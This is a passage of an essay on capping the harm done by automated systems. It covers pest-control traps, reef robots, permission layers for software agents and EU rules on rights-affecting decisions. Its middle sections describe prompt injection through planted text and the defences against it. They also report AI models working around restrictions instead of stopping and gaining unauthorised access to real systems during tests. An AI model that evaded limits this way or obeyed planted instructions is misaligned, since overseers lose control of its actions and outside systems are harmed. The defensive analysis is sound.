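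Two shorter trials also recorded no misfires. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* reports that 20 traps in South Australia did not fire at any of the 1,024 non-target animals and objects that passed. Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports that six traps on one Kangaroo Island farm fired at 13 of 20 cats and at no other animals in more than 1,300 encounters. That record supports a misfire rate below about 0.23%, but only for the mix of animals on that farm. In *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025), the anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith, who spent time with the trap's users, reports that when they took it from the desert to places such as Kangaroo Island and the northern rainforests, it fired at animals including koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs.

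### Where the poison goes

The size of the dose is the best protection when the trap fires at the wrong animal. Many Australian animals tolerate 1080 well. Pedler and colleagues' figures imply that an average female red kangaroo would have to swallow 10 cartridges' worth to reach the dose that kills half of such animals. For a bilby the figure is only 1.5 cartridges, so one shot delivers two thirds of that dose. That margin is thin, though Pedler and colleagues think the bilby was unlikely to have suffered.

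Small doses can also add up. A dose of 4.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half of Tasmanian devils. An 8-kilogram adult would need about four cartridges to reach that dose, and a young devil of 2.5 kilograms just over one. Rickards and colleagues warn that repeated hits could kill even adults, and that repeat visits become more likely as people install more traps. The danger is limited because the poison leaves a mammal's body within about a day, and only 2 of the 38 devils they could identify in the wild appeared more than once. Still, a cap on each shot offers little protection to a devil that passes several traps in one night. Requiring a minimum distance between traps would help more.

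Cats carry the poison away from the trap. Those fitted with satellite collars walked 230 to 700 metres before they died, and scavengers could reach all the carcasses. The poison, 1080, does not break down readily in a dead animal, so it could poison whatever eats the cat. Pedler and colleagues want researchers to measure how much poison remains in and on the carcasses.

The cats also react to the traps. Staff sometimes loaded too few cartridges, so a trap fired with a loud noise but no gel. A male cat that experienced this lived for at least nine more months, often near the traps, but none of them photographed him again. Another cat got into a fenced reserve and repeatedly avoided the traps set for it. The traps photographed it six times without firing, and one fired on its seventh pass.

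Other cats may replace those the traps kill. Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, ran four trials in the forests of Western Australia. Cat detections fell significantly compared with an untreated area in only one of them, and Wayne and colleagues suggest that rapid reinvasion may explain the results of the other three. In the desert, cameras detected cats 19 times per 100 nights where the traps were running and 46 times outside. This difference is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one pair of areas, and cats could move between them.

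A later trial in Western Australia used traps with AI recognition. Page reports in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that cat activity fell, but scientists are still analysing the data and considering whether neighbouring cats or foxes moved in and whether the remaining cats became more active. Better recognition will not answer either question, because both concern what happens after the trap has hit the right animal.

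This takes a lot of human work. Reardon-Smith found that rangers typically leave a trap in camera-only mode for several months while they train it for the local wildlife. One ranger levelled the ground with a shovel and put the trap on artificial grass to keep mud off its sensors. A national parks employee told her that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm." The desert and Tasmanian studies may also be biased, because John Read, who heads the company that makes the trap, co-wrote both.

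### Robots that inject starfish

The crown-of-thorns starfish eats coral and has caused about 40% of the Great Barrier Reef's loss of coral cover. Roboticists at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built an underwater robot, COTSbot, to find the starfish with cameras and inject them with bile salts. According to QUT's *COTSbot eliminating invasive reef species*, the robot can search for up to eight hours and deliver more than 200 injections.

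The roboticists gave the robot independence in stages. At first they watched through its cameras over a cable, confirmed each identification and approved each injection. Once it worked well under supervision, they let it act alone and monitored the results, as Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* describes. This is a sensible use of an approval gate because the approvals are temporary, they come from attentive experts, and each one also tests the robot.

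QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* reports 99.4% accuracy in detecting the starfish, but doesn't say how many other animals were injected by mistake. Even at that accuracy, many injections could be wrong. Suppose the robot examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are starfish. It would find 99 of them. If it also misidentified 0.6% of the other 9,900 objects, it would inject 59 of those, and more than a third of its injections would be wrong. One of the developers told Cosmos that the goal was to avoid any such mistakes and that detection was "extremely precise", which is reassuring but doesn't measure how often the robot injects the wrong animal.

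A smaller successor, RangerBot, followed. Smithsonian magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* reports that there were five at launch and that their developer described them as tools to extend existing programmes, not replace them. The main cull still relies on people. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (2025) reports that divers killed more than 73,000 starfish in 3,448 dives, or about 21 per dive. One robot run could therefore match ten dives, but a robot with a recognition fault could also make as many mistakes in a day as a careless diver makes in ten dives.

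### Permissions for software agents

A software agent's outputs are easier to restrict than a squirt of gel if they are tool calls, in which the agent names an operation and supplies the details. Zhu and Cai explain that the service receiving a call can check who sent it, reject it if it is malformed and record it. This is much harder when an agent clicks through a website. They also find that the range of actions open to agents has grown faster than the evidence that their authorisation, recovery and checking work.

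*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a small program between the agent and its tools. The program holds rules about which tools the agent may call and with what data. For example, it might allow payments only to five named suppliers and only under €200. No AI model takes part in the check, so a cleverly worded web page cannot override the rules. Shi and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks containing planted text that is meant to hijack the agent. The share of successful attacks fell from 41.2% to 2.2%, and the agent did its ordinary work almost as well.

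If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.2% chance of success on each one would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

Rules about single calls also do little to stop outputs that are harmless separately but cause harm together. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which addresses this by tracking data from one step to the next. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a supplier's latest invoice to an accountant.

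1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, look up the accountant's address, send the invoice.
2. Another model reads the emails and extracts the invoice, but it cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

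An instruction planted in an email, such as one to send all invoices to a stranger, can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. If the planted text gives a false address for the accountant, the label shows that the address came from an untrusted email, and the policy can block the call. The same labels could stop the agent from emailing a customer list to a supplier, even though it is allowed to read the list and to email the supplier.

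On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL works poorly when the plan depends on what an email contains, such as when a user asks the agent to "do whatever the landlord's message asks". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft, use similar labels in FIDES, a system that lets the agent plan as it goes but hides untrusted content from the planning model until it is needed.

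These tests used models that are now old, and current ones would probably complete more of the tasks, with or without a defence. The other gaps depend less on the model. CaMeL does not prevent planted text from making a summary false, and a user who acts on that summary may do the harm instead of the agent. Someone also has to write the policies, and users will get tired of reading the calls referred to them if there are too many. A rule applied to each call separately will let an agent email 10,000 customers, as long as each email is acceptable on its own.

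### Restrictions that models worked around

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of cases in which its Claude models had affected real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

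The review gives reason to doubt limits that exist only as instructions. Such a limit works only if the model stops when it reaches it, instead of working around it to finish the task. The UK AI Security Institute's study of Mythos 5 also found that an explicit ban greatly reduced attacks but did not end them.

Limits enforced outside the model worked better, though not perfectly. Anthropic had earlier searched records of its recent tests for cases of a model breaking out of a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment. In tests run inside its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited mistakes staff made when setting up sandboxes, but none of these cases compromised an outside system. The search relied on Anthropic's own automated monitors, which may have missed some cases.

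A different set-up error had worse results. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Several models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems. The network isolation was missing rather than defective. People can find an open connection by inspecting the network before a test starts, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model will obey a written instruction.

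Anthropic has since added a check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. The check blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Because this runtime guard has to recognise an escape attempt, it can make mistakes that disconnecting the network cable would avoid.

### Do imperfect limits still cap the harm?

Supporters of control by design can reply that a limit doesn't have to be perfect. Even if a device misreads its surroundings or an agent follows a planted instruction, the limit still puts a ceiling on the damage. In symbols, if m devices can each produce at most k outputs, and no output does more than h units of harm, then

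total harm ≤ m × k × h,

provided the harms simply add up. The reply is sound when all three numbers are known and small.

Limiting the cat trap's outputs comes close to limiting its effects. Ten traps with 10 cartridges each can hit at most 100 animals before somebody reloads them, and most native animals would survive a single shot. This limit on harm holds even if the recognition software fails completely. It is weaker for devils, because their doses can add up, and it doesn't count scavengers.

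The two drones' budgets limit the harm they can do, but the limit is much too high. If both drones mistook the stream for a track and released their full budgets onto it, the stream would receive 30 litres, a hundred times what it tolerates. That is less harmful than two full tanks, but it would still kill the fish. A limit based on the expected effect therefore only loosely limits the worst effect, so designers should calculate both.

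With software agents, h is usually the weak point. A shopping agent limited to €1,000 a day can't lose more than that in a day, because each euro does the same damage. But a cap of five emails a day gives almost no protection if one email can contain the entire customer list. CaMeL's labels reduce h instead of k by limiting what an email may contain and who may receive it. An instruction doesn't cap any of the three, since the model may not follow it.

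That leaves m, the number of devices, which the maker of a single device doesn't control. A regulator that approves drones one model at a time can check the tank and the nozzle, but 20 farmers along the same stream may each buy an approved drone. The drones' combined budgets would let 6 litres drift into the water, even if every drone worked exactly as approved.

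## Can limits on outputs protect people's rights?

A designer can't protect people's rights by setting a tolerable total of violations and dividing it among devices, because treating one person fairly doesn't make up for wronging another. A bank that turns away a customer because of her surname has wronged her, even if it treats 9,999 others fairly. Dividing a total suits harms like pesticide in a stream, because the stream tolerates a certain amount and a litre from one drone does much the same damage as a litre from another.

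### Why a right is not like a stream

Whether an output violates someone's rights often depends on facts about that person. A bank can lawfully refuse a loan if the applicant can't repay it, but not if its software marked her down for her ethnic origin, though the refusal letters may be identical in both cases. A drone needs its position to lock a nozzle near water, whereas the bank's software would need to detect its own bias to block only the unlawful letters.

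Averages can also hide harm concentrated in one group. Suppose a bank's software decides 10,000 loan applications, wrongly refuses 100 and gets the rest right. The bank can report 99% accuracy, but if all 100 are among the 400 applicants who recently arrived from abroad, the software has wronged a quarter of that group. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors, helps with this problem by assessing fairness separately from reliability.

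To find the pattern, though, the bank needs to know which group each person belongs to. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets organisations process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, but only when other data would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A bank that only uses a system may do this but does not have to.

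Designers can limit outputs that affect rights in four main ways. A city that uses AI to handle applications for housing benefit could

- forbid an output altogether, such as a guess about the applicant's mental health;
- let the software advise, while an official makes every decision;
- let it grant clear cases but never refuse one;
- let it decide clear cases either way and refer doubtful ones to an official.

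### Forbidding an output

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025. They include inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The 2026 regulation added two bans that took effect on 2 December, one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material and one on AI that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent.

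Under the ban on intimate images, the same picture can be lawful with consent and unlawful without it, so a filter cannot enforce the ban by examining only the picture. For systems intended to make such images, the regulation's preamble therefore calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A filter that blocked all nudity would be easier to test, but it would also block medical simulations, which the regulation leaves lawful.

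The ban also allows for imperfect safeguards. A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden images. If the images are only a foreseeable and reproducible result, the company may still sell the system with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, these can include safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the images.

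A complete ban works best for outputs that have no good use. It doesn't suit the city's refusals, because some applicants don't qualify.

### Letting the device advise but not decide

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

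In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody could properly answer the applicant, because the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

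The ruling is sensibly based on how people use the advice rather than what its supplier calls it, but it sets no threshold for "strongly".

Experience suggests that advice often becomes the decision. From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica that, after software had flagged claims, doctors at the US insurer Cigna signed more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending 1.2 seconds on each on average. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine tests.

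Automation bias explains some of this, but even an attentive adviser may miss the same errors as the machine. In *Right to Life, Liberty and Security of Persons*, Stahl (2023) describes an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues used AI to falsify breast scans. The falsified scans misled diagnostic software in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Five radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

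In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the GDPR that would change Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present rule as a general ban that the proposal would loosen. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, offered a compromise that kept the prohibition. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) says the compromise would make the contract exception easier to use, because a company would not have to show that only a fully automated decision was possible.

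White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has one too. Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to agree its position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until the reform becomes law, the old wording and the SCHUFA ruling stand.

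### Letting the device grant but not refuse

A grant-only system lets software approve applications but not refuse them, which guards against the more harmful kind of mistake. Someone wrongly refused housing benefit may lose their home, while a wrong approval loses the city some money.

California's SB 1120 takes this approach to health insurance. Since January 2025, AI and other software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds based even partly on medical necessity. A doctor or another competent health professional must decide what is medically necessary, considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a case could hardly consider all of these. The law clearly forbids adverse decisions by software. It might also rule out automatic approvals, which people often say it allows, because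 the text reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician.

German data protection law lets insurers decide certain requests entirely by computer if the customer gets what they asked for.

Some public administrations also automate only the favourable answer. Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has used software to sort visitor visa applications, at first from China and India. The software can find a routine applicant eligible, although an officer still checks matters such as security. It cannot refuse anyone, and officers decide all the other cases. A large public service has run this system for years, so the approach is practical, but that doesn't tell us how applicants fare when officers decide their cases.

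They may fare badly without a single refusal by the machine. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, all of them entitled to the benefit. The software grants 80% of the first group's applications and 50% of the second's on the day they arrive, and officials grant the rest after 90 days. The average waits are

first group: 0.2 × 90 = 18 days

second group: 0.5 × 90 = 45 days.

An audit of refusals would find nothing wrong, because there were no refusals to check. But a tenant who is three months behind with the rent may already have lost her flat, in which case the delay had the same effect as a refusal. An official might also treat an application with suspicion because it was not approved automatically.

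SB 1120's ban on delay is aimed at this problem, but an insurer could reply that a shortage of doctors, not its software, causes the queue. Under a firmer rule, the benefit would start automatically if no official had decided within ten days, though the city could still stop it later. This would give the city a strong reason to employ enough officials.

The design also assumes that wrongly granting an application is harmless. But wrongly granting a firearms licence puts other people at risk. For these licences, a city might let software refuse an application until a human reviews it, but never grant one.

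### Referring doubtful cases

German tax offices have used the last design since 2017. A computer can issue a tax assessment by itself if there is no reason for an official to look at the case. Risk software picks out returns that need attention, and an official must also look at a return if the taxpayer writes in its free-text field. The law also requires officials to examine a random selection of returns.

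The last two features make up for the main weakness of referral, which is that software doesn't refer cases it decides wrongly but with high confidence. A taxpayer who knows her case is unusual doesn't have to rely on the software to flag it. Random checks show how often the decisions that weren't referred are wrong. If software decides 90,000 cases by itself, and officials re-examine a random 900 and find 9 errors, then about 900 of the 90,000 decisions are probably wrong.

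Referring a case to a person can also cause harm. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of fraud or error, and sent those with high scores to an official. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The official was not told why the software had picked the family, and the authority suspended payments to families under investigation. Although a person was supposed to examine each doubtful case, families lost income because of a score that nobody could explain to them. A referral should therefore come with the reasons for it, and the person's position should stay the same until someone decides.

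### A camera at a station

Suppose police put a facial recognition camera at the gates of a railway station. In a day it scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted. It recognises 90% of wanted people and falsely matches 0.1% of everyone else.

True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Share of alerts that are right: 9 / 109 ≈ 8%

The camera wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people, but they so outnumber the people it is meant to find that 11 of every 12 alerts are false. For half the alerts to be right, the false-match rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

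The effect of those 100 mistakes on people depends on the output. If a match locks the gate, the gate shuts in 100 innocent people a day. If 20 people are queueing behind each of them, it holds up another 2,000. A locked gate is also dangerous in a fire.

If a match only alerts an officer, the officer can compare the two pictures before approaching anyone. Suppose officers dismiss 80 of the 100 false alerts and, by mistake, one of the nine true ones. They then approach 20 innocent people and eight wanted ones. A gate that locks on every match catches one more wanted person than the officers do, but it also holds 80 more innocent people.

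Officers may fail to catch many of a facial recognition system's false matches. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed trials by London's Metropolitan Police and counted 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, but 14 of those stops were of the wrong person. Human review raised the share of correct matches from 19% of alerts to 36% of stops.

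The technology has improved considerably. For the year to September 2025, the same force reported 10 false alerts among about 3 million faces. At that rate, the camera at the station would produce about one false alert every three days, and about 97% of its alerts would be right. But eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias, particularly without figures on who walked past the cameras, but they illustrate why a low average error rate doesn't show that a system is equally accurate for everyone.

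The 0.1% in the example could hide a similar disparity. If 90,000 of the passengers have a false-match rate of 0.05% and the other 10,000 have a rate of 0.55%, there are 45 false alerts in the first group and 55 in the second, still 100 altogether. But a member of the smaller group is 11 times as likely to face a false alert. The risk can be even higher for an individual. A commuter who closely resembles a wanted man might set off the camera every morning.

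Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for abducted people or for suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, and may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a facial recognition match. Holding someone behind a gate solely because of a match would very probably break that rule, but alerting an officer would not.

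Under either limit, the camera still scans the faces of 99,990 people whom nobody is looking for. Anyone who regards the scanning itself as the violation will want to forbid the system rather than restrict its outputs.

### How an assessment can lead to a limit

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method for deciding such questions, the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment (HUDERIA). Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) drew up a detailed proposal for it in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, and the Council's committee on AI adopted a version as non-binding guidance in November 2024. HUDERIA's four parts might apply to the camera as follows.

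1. *Analyse the context.* Many passengers have no other way to get to work, so they can't avoid the camera. Only 8% of alerts will be right.
2. *Involve the people affected.* Passengers report that a police officer questioning them in front of colleagues is humiliating, however short the conversation. A disability group points out that some people would panic behind a locked gate.
3. *Assess the impact.* The team considers how serious each harm is, how many people it affects, how likely it is and whether anyone can undo it. A missed train is a small harm, but it happens 100 times a day. An injury in a locked gate is rare and may be permanent.
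4. *Plan how to reduce it.* The camera may send an officer an alert with both pictures, and that is all it may do. The officer compares them before approaching anyone. The system deletes the faces of people it doesn't match, and the police publish false alerts by group every month.

This limit rests on judgment, unlike a pesticide budget, which can be calculated. Another team might give more weight to the wanted people and accept the gate. But the method links each restriction to an identified harm, so a later team can decide whether the reason still applies.

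Leslie and colleagues also proposed an assurance case, a structured argument that sets out a claim and the evidence for it. It would be hard to support a claim that officers treat passengers respectfully, but easy to show that no match can lock a gate if no cable or network connects the camera to the gates. An inspector can check for such a connection in an afternoon.

The AI Act makes a simpler assessment compulsory for some organisations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires them to describe how and how often they will use a high-risk system, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the authority that supervises the market. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use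 AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers that use hiring software.

The duty starts on 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet tell how well it works. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The 2026 regulation also lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment focused on how long police store facial data may not have covered the gate.

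Article 27 requires an assessment that lists risks and measures, but it does not require any particular limit on outputs. The organisation that wants to use the system writes the assessment. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI can also affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies. Another article, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, treats the duty as a minimum, which would allow national authorities to scrutinise systems more strictly. A country could require every assessment to state which outputs the organisation considered removing but kept, and why.

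### Human judgement or clear limits

Some people believe that only individual human judgement can protect rights. They think a person whose home or liberty is at stake should be able to explain herself to someone who can understand her and be persuaded. They argue that no list of criteria will account for the applicant who missed a deadline because she was caring for a dying parent.

Some evidence suggests that people correct unfair advice from software. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of child neglect, and staff decide which ones to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the software alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was right, but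 it does show that the staff didn't simply approve the software's scores.

Others answer that people discriminate too, and less visibly. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombians who sought asylum in Miami had an 88% chance of success with one judge and a 5% chance with another in the same building, though both judges heard people individually. An auditor can test software with 10,000 invented applications that differ only in surname, but can't test a judge that way. Once the auditor finds a fault, a single correction to the software applies to every later case.

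Consistency is a strong argument for clear limits, but a weaker one for letting software refuse people. It helps little if the software is wrong, and software can repeat one error across a whole country in a day. The clearest limits in this field, such as "never refuse" or "never lock the gate", are easy to audit because they leave contested decisions to people.

Limits on outputs also leave people's prejudices in place. Under a grant-only system, a person makes every refusal, so an auditor should look for discrimination in those refusals. The 2026 regulation strengthens the right of equality bodies and similar authorities to obtain the documents that the AI Act requires. Those documents describe the software and may reveal very little about how the official decided to refuse the tenant.
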